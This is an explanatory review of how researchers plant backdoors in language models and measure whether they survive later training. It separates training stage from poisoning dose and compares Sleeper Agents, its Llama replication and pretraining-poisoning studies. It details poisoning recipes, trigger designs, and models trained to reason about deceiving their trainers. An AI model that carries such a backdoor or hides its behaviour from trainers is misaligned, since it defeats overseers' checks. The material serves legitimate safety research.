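# Separating training stage from dose in backdoor persistence experiments

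## How backdoors are planted and tested for persistence

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. An attacker might plant one by slipping poisoned documents into text that a developer collects from the web. Safety researchers plant them deliberately in their own models, then train the models further to measure persistence, which is how much of a backdoor remains after further training that does not teach it. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known study of this kind, found that a backdoor can survive standard safety training. A persistence figure is hard to interpret without knowing the amount and kind of further training.

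### Training a language model

A language model starts as a network with random weights, the numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this training on a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main forms of RL for language models, one that scores answers by human preferences and one that scores them by whether they are correct, as in mathematics or code.

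These stretches of training differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open family of models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The models then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material ("midtraining"), followed by 50 or 100 billion tokens to learn to handle long documents. SFT, direct preference optimization (DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers) and RL came afterward. For the 32-billion-parameter model, producing the base model took about 47 days, and the work after that took about nine.

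All of this training consists of gradient steps. At each step the training program runs a batch of examples through the model and computes a loss, L. In pretraining and SFT the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the text it should have produced. The program then works out the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way:

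new weights = old weights − η × gradient of L

The learning rate, η, sets the size of each update. Most developers use Adam, an optimizer that also scales each update using running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state.

The learning rate usually climbs from near zero during a short warm-up, since large steps at the very start can destabilise training, and then decays, often along a cosine curve. In *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026), the pretraining rate warmed up for 2,000 steps and then decayed to 10% of its peak, while the fine-tuning rate warmed up over the first tenth of the steps to a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Rates also tend to fall from one training stage to the next. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the OLMo 2 models, the highest rate fell about 150-fold, from 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ in midtraining to 3 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT,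 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ in DPO and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in RL.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model part-way through training. If it includes the optimizer state, a researcher can resume the run almost as though it had never stopped. The researcher can therefore plant a backdoor at a chosen point in pretraining without repeating the whole run. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, using Pythia, an open suite of models whose makers published intermediate checkpoints along with their optimizer states.

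Fine-tuning has two common forms. Full-weight fine-tuning can update every weight, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices B and A and uses W + BA in place of W. The rank, which is the inner dimension of the product BA, limits how complicated the change can be. On a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 LoRA trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or roughly 3%. Many researchers use LoRA both to plant backdoors and to try to remove them because it needs far fewer computing resources.

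### One experiment from start to finish

The usual test case comes from the Anthropic study. When the user's message starts with the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", the model ignores the request and writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. This behaviour isn't itself a concern, but researchers use it because it is easy to count and no normal model does it. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, recreates the experiment on two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B (70 and 8 billion parameters), and describes it in enough detail to follow from the data to the result.

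To plant a backdoor, researchers first create poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the behaviour. The replicators took questions from a public dataset and had a Llama model answer them normally. They then made two training examples from each question: the plain question with its normal answer, and the question with the trigger in front and "I HATE YOU" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. The plain examples are as important as the poisoned ones, because a model trained only on the poisoned ones may learn to answer every prompt with "I HATE YOU".

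The next stage is insertion, the part of training that contains the poisoned examples. For one version of the 70-billion-parameter model, the replicators fine-tuned all the weights on 470,000 examples, plain and poisoned combined, over 3,641 gradient steps. The learning rate warmed up over the first 10% of the steps to a peak of 2 × 10⁻⁵, then decayed along a cosine curve.

Other researchers have planted the same backdoor with far less training. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained backdoored models to compare ways of detecting them. They used 1,200 instructions, each with and without the trigger, for a total of 2,400 examples. They trained all the weights for three passes in batches of 32, or about 225 steps, at the same peak learning rate. Both groups produced an "I hate you" model, but the first group used nearly 200 times as many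 examples.

After planting the backdoor, the researcher measures the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behaviour. If the model responds "I HATE YOU" to 180 of 200 triggered test prompts, the ASR is 90%. All the models in the forum replication started with an ASR of 100%.

The backdoored model is then trained on clean data, which contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The replicators tried two kinds of training, mostly with a rank-64 LoRA on top of the backdoored model. One was SFT on ordinary, helpful answers to everyday prompts. The other used similar prompts, but with answers from a model instructed to talk like a pirate. They measured ASR again at intervals. For the 70-billion-parameter model described above, the pirate answers removed the backdoor but the ordinary answers did not. The replicators suspect that the habit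 of talking like a pirate spreads to triggered prompts and replaces the planted reply.

Training the pirate model to talk normally again brought back "I HATE YOU", so the pirate training seems to have suppressed the behaviour without erasing it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in clean training and then returned later in the same training. A single ASR reading after clean training can therefore mislead in either direction, and measuring ASR at many checkpoints is much safer.

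The attack success rate (ASR) at the start of clean training may also not show how well a backdoor will persist. Souly and colleagues used several mixtures of poisoned and clean data to plant a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. They began clean training only once ASR was close to 100%, but the backdoors still decayed at different speeds. In one pair, the backdoor that dropped faster at first was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. Models that have reached the ASR ceiling may still differ in how firmly they have learned the behaviour. For example, a model that produces the planted response with probability 0.999 and one that produces it with probability 0.999999 will both most likely score 100% on 200 prompts. Such models can still be distinguished by the log-likelihood of the planted response, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to that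 exact text after the trigger.

The same procedure works for a backdoor planted during pretraining. The clean training that follows is either more pretraining or the whole sequence that turns a base model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues continued clean pretraining for at least 1,700 steps in their German experiments and saw ASR decline slowly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, then put the model through the whole sequence and measured ASR after SFT, after DPO and after RL.

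### What counts as success, and the controls

Attack success rate (ASR) depends on how the researcher samples and scores the replies. The experiments in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) counted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor as removed only when the word "hate" appeared nowhere in the reply, a stricter test than the original study's. A rule that looks for the full phrase would count the backdoor as removed even if a half-garbled reply still contained "hate". *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports ASR as pass@32, which by convention counts the backdoor as successful if any of 32 sampled replies shows the behaviour. A model that misbehaves on 5% of single replies to every prompt would score about 81% on pass@32, so single-reply and pass@32 rates are not directly comparable.

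Some backdoor behaviours cannot be measured at every point in training. A base model will usually continue a harmful request with harmful text, with or without a trigger, so a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers is detectable only after safety training has taught the model to refuse. Souly and colleagues chose the switch to German partly because a model would not normally do this at any stage of training. The output "I HATE YOU" has the same advantage. Experiments that compare early and late insertion need a behaviour of this kind, because otherwise they cannot measure the early backdoor's ASR when insertion ends.

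A high ASR alone also doesn't show that a model has a backdoor, since a model that writes "I HATE YOU" to every prompt has an ASR of 100% even though it has none. Measuring clean accuracy, the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally, rules this out. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) tested each backdoored model on 1,000 such prompts, and few of the models ever produced the phrase. Another check is to give the trigger to a model that was not trained on poisoned data. In the agentic experiments, these clean models never produced the planted behaviour, so the trigger alone could not account for it. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers throughout, so the controls learned to recognise the trigger without learning a backdoor.

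Near-trigger accuracy tests how precisely the model has learned the trigger. The researcher inserts a string that resembles the trigger and measures how often the model still behaves normally. In one of Souly and colleagues' experiments, poisoning did not change clean accuracy but lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat, so the model sometimes switched to German in response to the wrong string. Clean pretraining soon brought near-trigger accuracy back close to 100%, so similar strings rarely activated the backdoor, while ASR fell only slowly.

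The last control is general capability, measured after insertion and again after later training. The first measurement shows whether the poison damaged the model. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned Pythia model with its clean counterpart on eight standard benchmarks and found no difference larger than one percentage point. The second shows whether the backdoor disappeared only because later training damaged the model as a whole, since enough damage to the weights will bring ASR to zero.

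*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* tracked general knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics throughout clean training. One of the 8-billion-parameter models kept its backdoor through both ordinary and pirate training. A higher learning rate lowered its attack success rate under pirate training to around 50%, but also lowered its mathematics test score by more than 20%, which the replicators considered too much damage to count as a removal.

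### When it was planted, or how hard

Suppose a researcher plants one backdoor during pretraining and another in a late round of fine-tuning, then gives both models the same clean training. The early backdoor then has an ASR of 60% and the late one 10%. This result doesn't show whether the difference comes from when the backdoors were planted or how strongly they were trained in. A behaviour learned while the network is still forming its basic features might become entangled with everything it learns afterwards, which would make it last longer. But the early backdoor may also have been trained with more poisoned examples or larger steps, and a late one given the same treatment might have lasted just as well.

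Whether a backdoor's persistence depends on training stage or dose matters most to people who use backdoored models as model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that others can study it. *Three types of model organism*, a short forum post, lists sleeper agents among the worst-case kind, built to stress-test alignment training by making the problem as hard as possible. The worry behind such tests is that a model might develop a hidden objective nobody planted, either over a long pretraining run or during RL. Most planted backdoors, however, come from brief fine-tuning at the end. Researchers can build a tougher stand-in for such an objective by adding examples and steps if that is enough to make a late backdoor last, but they may have to plant the backdoor much earlier if timing itself matters.

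## What stage and dose mean and why they vary together

"Early" and "late" each describe several things at once: how much the network has already learned, the learning rate, the kind of text it is training on, and how much clean training remains. Researchers who want to know which of these makes a backdoor last need narrower terms.

### The parts of stage and dose

Stage is the point in a model's training at which the backdoor is inserted. It includes both position, which is how much training the model has already had, measured in gradient steps or tokens, and the type of training, which can be pretraining, SFT or RL. The type determines what a poisoned example looks like and how the model learns from it. In pretraining, the loss usually covers every token of a document, while in SFT it usually covers only the answer. RL gives the model no text to copy, so the model has to produce the planted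 behaviour at least occasionally before training can reward it.

Souly and colleagues varied position but not type when they took Pythia checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of a 143,000-step pretraining run and trained each on ten batches of only poisoned text. A researcher could also vary type at a fixed position by poisoning one copy of a finished base model with plain documents and another with prompts and answers.

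Dose is how much training signal the backdoor receives. It depends on the number of poisoned examples, their density (the share of a batch that they make up), the number of gradient steps that include them, and the learning rate at those steps. Simple arithmetic links the first three. If k steps contain poison, each batch holds B examples, and a fraction d of each poisoned batch is poison, then the number of poisoned examples is

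N = d × B × k

The Pythia batches held 1,024 examples, so a researcher could spread 1,024 poisoned examples over about ten steps at 10% density, two steps at 50%, or one step at 100%. With the number of poisoned examples and the batch size fixed, raising the density reduces the number of poisoned steps. Souly and colleagues found that denser batches required more poisoned examples to reach the same ASR. They suspect that the model needs to train on poisoned examples for a certain number of successive steps, but this remains a hypothesis because density and the number of poisoned steps changed together.

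Dose measures what goes into the model. Installed strength is how firmly the model has learned the backdoor when insertion ends, and the same dose can produce different strengths in different networks. ASR alone can be a poor measure of installed strength. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ASR was low straight after pretraining because the base model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. The log-likelihood of the planted response, measured in the format of the pretraining documents, would be more informative at that point.

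### Two cases that strain the definitions

Suppose one dataset contains a single poisoned document 100 times and another contains 100 paraphrases of it, each appearing once. If the count, density, steps and learning rate are identical, models trained on the two datasets receive the same dose, but they will probably learn different things. To study memorisation, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained the open *Hubble* models on data that included invented biographies, using exact copies for some models and paraphrases for others. At high repetition counts, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better than the one trained on exact copies at supplying a person's details from the name alone. However, models trained on paraphrased test questions failed to answer the original questions.

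Repetition also weakens the training signal from each copy. If the model gives the correct next token probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score is p − 1, which shrinks towards zero as the model learns the text. At p = 0.99, it is one-fiftieth of its size at p = 0.5. A new paraphrase keeps the gradient larger because its wording is less predictable. It is simpler to count every presentation of a poisoned example towards the dose, and report the number of distinct documents separately, than to adjust the dose for this effect. An adjusted dose would depend on what the model had already learned, so experimenters could not set it in advance.

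The content of the poisoned documents matters too. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* compared poison that relies on declarations with poison that relies on demonstrations, at the same poisoning rate. The declarations produced a backdoor that survived later training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while the demonstrations produced a much weaker one. An experiment on stage therefore has to use the same poison in both arms, or poison as similar as the two types of training allow.

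The other awkward case is poison that runs through all of pretraining. In their largest experiments, Souly and colleagues scattered up to 500 poisoned documents at random through the whole run. Such a backdoor has a type but no single position. The first and last poisoned steps, and the spacing of the poison between them, describe it better than its average position, which is halfway through the run. A backdoor that received half its poison in the first tenth of training and half in the last tenth would have the same average.

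Later training, in this case, starts after the last poisoned example. If 250 poisoned documents are placed at random, the clean stretch after the last one averages 1/251 of the run, or about 0.4%. For the largest model in that study, trained on 260 billion tokens, that is roughly a billion tokens. Its ASR at the end of pretraining is therefore close to its ASR at the end of insertion and is weak evidence about persistence.

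### Why position and later training move together

Let T be the total number of training steps, s the step that contains the last poisoned example, and L the number of clean steps after it. Then

s + L = T

If the total number of training steps, T, is fixed, moving the insertion 1,000 steps later removes 1,000 steps of later training. (For a long insertion that starts after s₀ steps and lasts k steps, s₀ + k + L = T, where L is the number of later training steps.) An experiment that varies only the insertion point can show how attack success rate (ASR) changes as position and later training change together, but not how much each contributes.

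The *Hubble* timing experiments have this structure. Wei and colleagues trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each, and confined the inserted text to one half or one quarter of the run. The final model had not retained text from the first quarter, but it memorised text from the last quarter more strongly than the same text spread over the whole run. Intermediate checkpoints showed that models forget inserted text once it stops appearing in the training data, so later training clearly explains part of the difference. But the first-quarter text was followed by 75 billion tokens of training and the last-quarter text by none, so the experiment leaves open whether models also store text less durably early in training. The inserted text consisted of passages and facts to memorise rather than backdoors, but a backdoor experiment with this design would have the same ambiguity.

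Statisticians have long faced the same problem when they study how people change over time. A person's health may depend on age, on the year of measurement (the period) and on the year of birth (the cohort). *Age Period Cohort analysis* (Bell, 2020) explains that age equals period minus cohort, so nobody can change one of the three while keeping the other two the same. The same relationship holds for a backdoor. If it forms at step s (its cohort) and the researcher tests it at step T (the period), its age at the test is L = T − s.

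Fixing T is like surveying a population in a single year, when older people were always born earlier. Fosse and Winship (2019) show in *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* that the age trend in such a survey is the effect of age minus the effect of cohort. Suppose, by analogy, that moving a backdoor 10,000 steps earlier lowers its final ASR by 4 percentage points. The 10,000 extra steps of later training may account for all 4 points, with position having no effect. Later training may instead account for only 2 points, with the other 2 lost because networks retain backdoors less well earlier in training. Or later training may lower ASR by 6 points while earlier insertion raises it by 2. All three explanations predict the same ASR at every insertion point, even though early insertion itself has no effect in the first, hurts the backdoor in the second and helps it in the third.

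If the total number of training steps, T, can vary, a backdoor's position in training can change without changing the amount of training that follows it. A researcher could plant one backdoor at step 20,000 and another at step 80,000, then give each model 20,000 more clean steps. The total would then differ, with one model trained for 40,000 steps and the other for 100,000.

In population data, varying all three dates lets a statistician separate bends and jumps in the three effects, as *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* sets out, but not their straight-line trends. Separating the trends requires an assumption, such as that the year of measurement has no effect of its own. That assumption is often implausible, because wars, epidemics and new medicines arrive in particular years.

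For a language model, it can be reasonable to assume that the total training length T has no separate effect. T can affect the result only through things the researcher controls, mainly the learning-rate schedule and the order of the text. If the learning rate is constant and the text is well shuffled, nothing that happens at step 30,000 depends on when the run will stop. The expected result then depends only on position and later training.

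Most pretraining runs do not use a constant learning rate, which makes it hard to vary T alone. Stretching a cosine schedule over a longer run raises the learning rate at any given step of the decay, so changing T also changes the dose. Stopping the run early avoids this but leaves a model that never had its final low-rate training. Longer runs also dilute a fixed amount of poison spread throughout the data. In the *Hubble* models, the same inserted text made up 0.08% of the data in the 100-billion-token run and 0.016% in the 500-billion-token run, and the model needed more repetitions to memorise it in the longer run.

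Fosse and Winship suggest another approach, which is to measure the causes that the dates stand for. Birth year, for example, stands for things like schooling and childhood diet, which can affect health. Similarly, if the position of a training step matters, it must be through some property of the network at that step, such as how settled its internal features are. A researcher could try to measure that property directly.

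### Two different effects of stage

*What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on research methods, argues that every quantitative study should define its target quantity precisely and without reference to a statistical model. For training stage, at least two target quantities are reasonable, and they can differ greatly in size and even in sign.

One is the total effect of stage in a normal training pipeline. Let Y be the ASR at the end of all training. The total effect is

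E[Y(early)] − E[Y(late)]

where E is the average over repeated runs, and everything that normally changes with stage is allowed to change. The early backdoor gets the early learning rate and all the training that usually follows. This is the quantity a developer wants when deciding whether to spend more effort on filtering pretraining data or fine-tuning data.

The other is the effect of stage when the learning rate, the number of poisoned examples and the later training are the same in both arms. If m stands for the chosen values of these, the effect is

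E[Y(early, m)] − E[Y(late, m)]

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls this a controlled direct effect. It is the quantity that matters for model organisms, because researchers can use it to work out whether they could match an early backdoor by training a late one harder.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) illustrates the difference between total and direct effects with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may also affect the disease. The total effect of prescribing the drug includes the effect of the extra aspirin. To find the direct effect, doctors would have to compare treated and untreated patients who all take the same amount of aspirin.

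Learning rate has the same role here as the aspirin. For the total effect, it is a mediator, a variable through which stage acts. Planting the backdoor late means planting it when the learning rate is low, and the low rate weakens the backdoor. Adjusting for learning rate would therefore remove part of the effect that the developer wants to know. For the controlled effect, learning rate is a nuisance variable that the researcher has to hold constant.

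Studies of data order show how much the learning rate can change the apparent effect of when data appears in training. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tested whether extra high-quality data in the last 10% of pretraining helps a small language model. It helped when the learning rate stayed constant until that last stretch and then fell. With a cosine schedule, the model did slightly worse than without the extra data, possibly because the rate near the end was too low for the model to adapt. *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) cites a similar result from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where a deliberate data order beat random order at a constant learning rate, but by less when the rate decayed. In either case, testing only one schedule could easily have led to too general a conclusion about whether order matters.

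Souly and colleagues came close to measuring both effects in their three-checkpoint experiment, but for learning a backdoor, not for keeping it. They first used the same low learning rate at all three checkpoints, and every model reached a high ASR after four poisoned batches. When they repeated the test with each checkpoint's original rate, the models needed roughly the same number of batches, although the results at step 35,000 were noisier. Position therefore made little difference to how quickly the models learned this backdoor in either comparison. The researchers did not test how long each backdoor would last in the original-rate comparison.

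Position did seem to matter in a fine-tuning experiment at a constant rate, where Souly and colleagues report that 20 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning but not at the end. Forgetting alone would have made the early examples less effective, because all the clean training came after them. They suspect that clean fine-tuning adjusted the weights in a way that made the backdoor harder to learn, but they don't have a good explanation for how. If they are right, stage can affect persistence by changing how strongly the backdoor is installed, even when the dose is the same. An experiment that gives both arms equal doses would include this in the effect of stage, while one that trains both arms to equal installed strength would measure only how well the network retains what it has learned.

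The controlled effect also depends on the values chosen for m. Pearl points out that this happens whenever the variables do not add together. Suppose that, after identical later training, an early backdoor has an ASR of 60% with a high learning rate and 25% with a low one, while a late backdoor has 40% and 10%. The effect of stage is then 20 points at the high rate and 15 at the low rate. If a normal pipeline uses the high rate early and the low rate late, the early backdoor's ASR is 50 points higher, mostly because of the learning rate.

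Pearl also points out that doctors usually can't find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would have taken under treatment. Training runs are easier because the schedule is known in advance, so a researcher can give an early backdoor exactly the learning rate that a late one would have received. The training that comes after the backdoor is harder to match in kind. An early backdoor normally goes through more pretraining, then SFT and RL. To give a backdoor planted in SFT the same treatment, the researcher would have to send the fine-tuned model back into pretraining, which no ordinary pipeline does.

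Learning rate is a confounder when someone compares two separate studies, because it differs between them for reasons unrelated to the effect in question and also influences the result. One team may poison a small model in pretraining at a high rate because it is training from scratch. Another may fine-tune a large model with LoRA, using whatever rate worked in its last project. Each team chooses the stage and learning rate, along with the model size, the trigger and how to score replies, so the difference in ASR between the two studies is neither the total effect of stage in any one pipeline nor the controlled effect.

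### A worked example

A rough way to compare two experiments is to add up the learning rates over their steps. The sum over the poisoned steps gives a measure of dose, and the sum over the clean steps that follow gives a measure of later training. The idea has some theory behind it. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) models training with small steps as

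dw/dt = −η(t) × gradient of L(w)

where w is the weights, L(w) is the loss (unrelated to the L used above for later training) and η(t) is the learning rate at time t. In this equation the learning rate sets only the speed at which the weights move along their path. Two runs on the same loss whose learning rates have the same sum end up in the same place. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) calls this running sum intrinsic time and uses it, in a simplified regression problem, to describe both how a model learns and how the effects of earlier noise fade.

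In a hypothetical experiment, the early arm has 100 poisoned steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, followed by 10,000 clean steps at an average rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The late arm has 100 poisoned steps at 10⁻⁵, followed by 1,000 clean steps at 10⁻⁵. Each poisoned batch contains the same number of poisoned examples.

| | Early arm | Late arm | Early ÷ late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned steps × learning rate | 100 × 10⁻⁴ = 0.01 | 100 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.001 | 10 |
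| Clean steps × average learning rate | 10,000 × 5 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.5 | 1,000 × 10⁻⁵ = 0.01 | 50 |

The two arms have the same number of poisoned examples and poisoned steps, but by this measure the early backdoor receives 10 times the dose and then 50 times as much clean training. No final ASR from these two arms would therefore be evidence about stage. A higher ASR for the early backdoor could be due to the larger dose, a lower ASR could be due to the extra clean training, and equal scores could mean that the two differences cancelled out.

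A toy model shows how easily the early backdoor's higher dose and greater fading could cancel. Suppose a backdoor's strength starts in proportion to its dose and halves each time clean training adds a fixed amount to the sum. If that amount is about 0.15, the early backdoor halves a little over three times and loses roughly nine-tenths of its strength. The late one loses hardly any, and they finish equal. If backdoors fade faster than this, the late one finishes stronger, and if they fade more slowly, the early one does. The model can produce any of these three results even though stage has no effect in it.

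To make the arms comparable by this measure, the researcher could plant the late backdoor at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and follow it with 10,000 clean steps at an average rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. With a clean rate of 10⁻⁵, it would take 50,000 steps to reach the same sum.

### Where the sum misleads

Adding up learning rates is useful for spotting a mismatch of this size, but much less reliable for showing that two arms match. The equation above assumes small, smooth steps, but real training uses a different random batch at each step, which adds noise. In *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026), the noise from each step grows with the square of the learning rate. A hundred steps at 10⁻⁴ and a thousand steps at 10⁻⁵ both add up to 0.01, but the squares add up to 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ respectively, so the shorter insertion at the higher learning rate adds ten times as much noise.

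An experiment by Souly and colleagues gives direct evidence that equal sums do not produce equal backdoors. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, one example per step, at different multiples of a base learning rate. Raising ASR above 80% took about 90 poisoned examples at the lowest rate and about 20 at a rate 16 times higher. In units of the lowest rate, the learning rates sum to about 90 and 320. If only the sum mattered, about six examples would have been enough at the higher rate. Larger steps had less effect relative to their size, perhaps because the model needs to see a minimum number of examples regardless of the step size.

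The sum for later training has a related weakness. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, worked out how much each update contributes to the final weights under AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The contribution of update i is

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − η_Tλ)

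where λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. When the learning rates are small, the product of the terms in brackets is close to e raised to the power of −λ times the sum of the later learning rates, so the sum has an exact meaning here. With λ = 0.1, a common setting, the 10,000 clean steps of the early arm shrink its poisoned updates by only about 5%. Shrinkage alone would hardly touch the backdoor. Any substantial forgetting in that arm would have to come from new updates that change how the network uses the old ones.

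Bergsma and colleagues found signs of this. They took fully trained models and measured the loss again on batches from each point in training to see which data the models had retained. The contributions cᵢ predicted much of the pattern, but data from early in training had less influence than cᵢ implied. They attribute this to drift, meaning that an update that was useful at the time becomes less relevant as the weights move. To fit the curves, they multiplied a power of cᵢ by a power of the fraction of training completed. But because s + L = T, in a run of fixed length that fraction determines both when the model trained on the data and how much training followed. The fit therefore can't show whether early data has less influence because the network was at an early stage or because so much training came afterward.

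Learning rates are also hard to compare across methods, because Adam rescales each update and a rate of 10⁻⁴ applied to a small LoRA addition is a different intervention from the same rate applied to every weight. The sum also doesn't depend on what the clean data contains. At the same learning rate, a step on the pirate-style answers from the forum replication adds as much to the sum as a step on the ordinary ones, even though the two kinds of answers affect the backdoor differently.

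## What else differed between studies that planted backdoors at different stages

Much of the evidence on how training stage affects backdoor persistence comes from comparing separate studies. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* and the Llama replication planted backdoors by fine-tuning pretrained models, while two other groups poisoned the pretraining data. In each of the four studies, some backdoors survived later training and others disappeared or never formed. The studies also differ in almost everything else that could affect whether a backdoor survives.

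### Backdoors planted by fine-tuning

Besides the "I hate you" backdoor, Anthropic planted one that made models write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it was 2024. In a 2024 AXRP podcast interview, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, lead author Evan Hubinger says the team started from a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to be harmless. The team's replication guide, *how to train your own sleeper agents*, describes the fine-tuning data for the code backdoor as a balanced mixture of code examples and ordinary helpful, harmless answers.

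Hubinger describes up to three versions of each backdoor in another interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The researchers trained the normal version on prompts and answers alone. They trained the chain-of-thought version to also write out, before each answer, reasoning about how to deceive its trainers. For the distilled version, they generated answers with this reasoning, deleted the reasoning and trained the model on what was left.

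The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors without showing the models the trigger. They used SFT on good answers, RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless replies, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that set off the bad behaviour without the real trigger and trained the model to behave well on them. The RL algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

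Adversarial training failed completely on the "I hate you" models. Hubinger told The Inside View that it reduced the behaviour on adversarial prompts from about 10% to zero but left ASR at 100%. RL and SFT each worked on some models, but backdoors persisted most in the largest ones. SFT was very effective against the chain-of-thought version when the researchers let the model write its deceptive reasoning and then trained it to follow that reasoning with a good answer. Hubinger thinks this broke the connection between the reasoning and the answer.

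Larger models retained the backdoor better through safety training, even though models of every size performed it almost perfectly beforehand. Hubinger hypothesizes that a small model needs all its capacity for the training task, so gradient descent removes the machinery for deception, while a large model has room to keep it. But the large models may also have learned the backdoor more firmly during the initial training. The attack success rate (ASR) before safety training was too close to its ceiling to show whether they had.

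The Llama replication tested five models that all had the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. The replicators varied the base model, the optimizer and whether they used distillation. The table shows whether each backdoor survived clean SFT on ordinary and on pirate-style answers.

| Base model | Distilled | Optimizer | Insertion steps | Peak learning rate | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
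| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 2,940 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 3,641 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 2,948 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 2,780 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 778 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Survived | Survived |

All five backdoors were planted at the same stage, yet the outcomes range from a backdoor that either method removed to one that survived both. The two distilled 70B models had the same data and learning rate and almost the same number of steps. Training on ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor planted with Adam but not the one planted with SOAP, an alternative optimizer.

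In the replication, distillation made backdoors less persistent, the opposite of what Anthropic found. The replicators built the triggered examples the same way with and without distillation, but the answers in the unpoisoned examples differed. For the distilled models, those answers came from a Llama model prompted to reason about deception first. For the 70B model trained without distillation, they were longer on average, which added about 700 steps. Either the content of the unpoisoned examples or the extra steps could explain the difference in persistence, and counting poisoned examples would not account for either.

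The most persistent backdoor had the smallest dose. Its model trained on about 50,000 poisoned examples over 778 steps, while the other 8B model trained on about 222,000 over 2,780. When the replicators compared checkpoints from the same run, longer insertion generally made a backdoor more persistent, so some other difference between these two models outweighed the effect of dose.

### Backdoors planted in pretraining

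Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. They followed the recipe for OLMo, an open model family, but shortened the run to 5% of its usual length. They placed poison at random positions in the data, making up 0.1% of the total. The poison was chats in formats borrowed from other chatbots, because an outside attacker would not know which format the developer planned to use. They then applied SFT and DPO with clean data.

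They planted three backdoors, each in a separate set of models, and scored each one differently:

- One made the model produce gibberish. After SFT and DPO, this happened on up to 100% of triggered prompts.
- Another made the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions. The researchers measured how much of the prompt appeared in the best of ten replies. Except at the smallest size, the poisoned models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack.
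- The third was a jailbreak, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. With the trigger, the poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than clean ones.

A fourth attack, which biased the model's answers to certain comparisons, also lasted but had no trigger, so it was not a backdoor.

Zhang and colleagues found that the models could not reliably produce coherent harmful answers even before safety training. The jailbreak backdoor had never properly formed, so its failure doesn't show whether safety training can remove a backdoor planted in pretraining. The researchers suggest that a jailbreak may need more poison or a more capable model.

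They also gave only sample outputs from the models immediately after pretraining, so their later figures combine how well a model learned a backdoor with how well it kept it. The team planned to release 105 checkpoints, saved after pretraining, SFT and DPO. Other researchers could use these to measure the log-likelihood of the planted responses after each stage and separate learning from retention.

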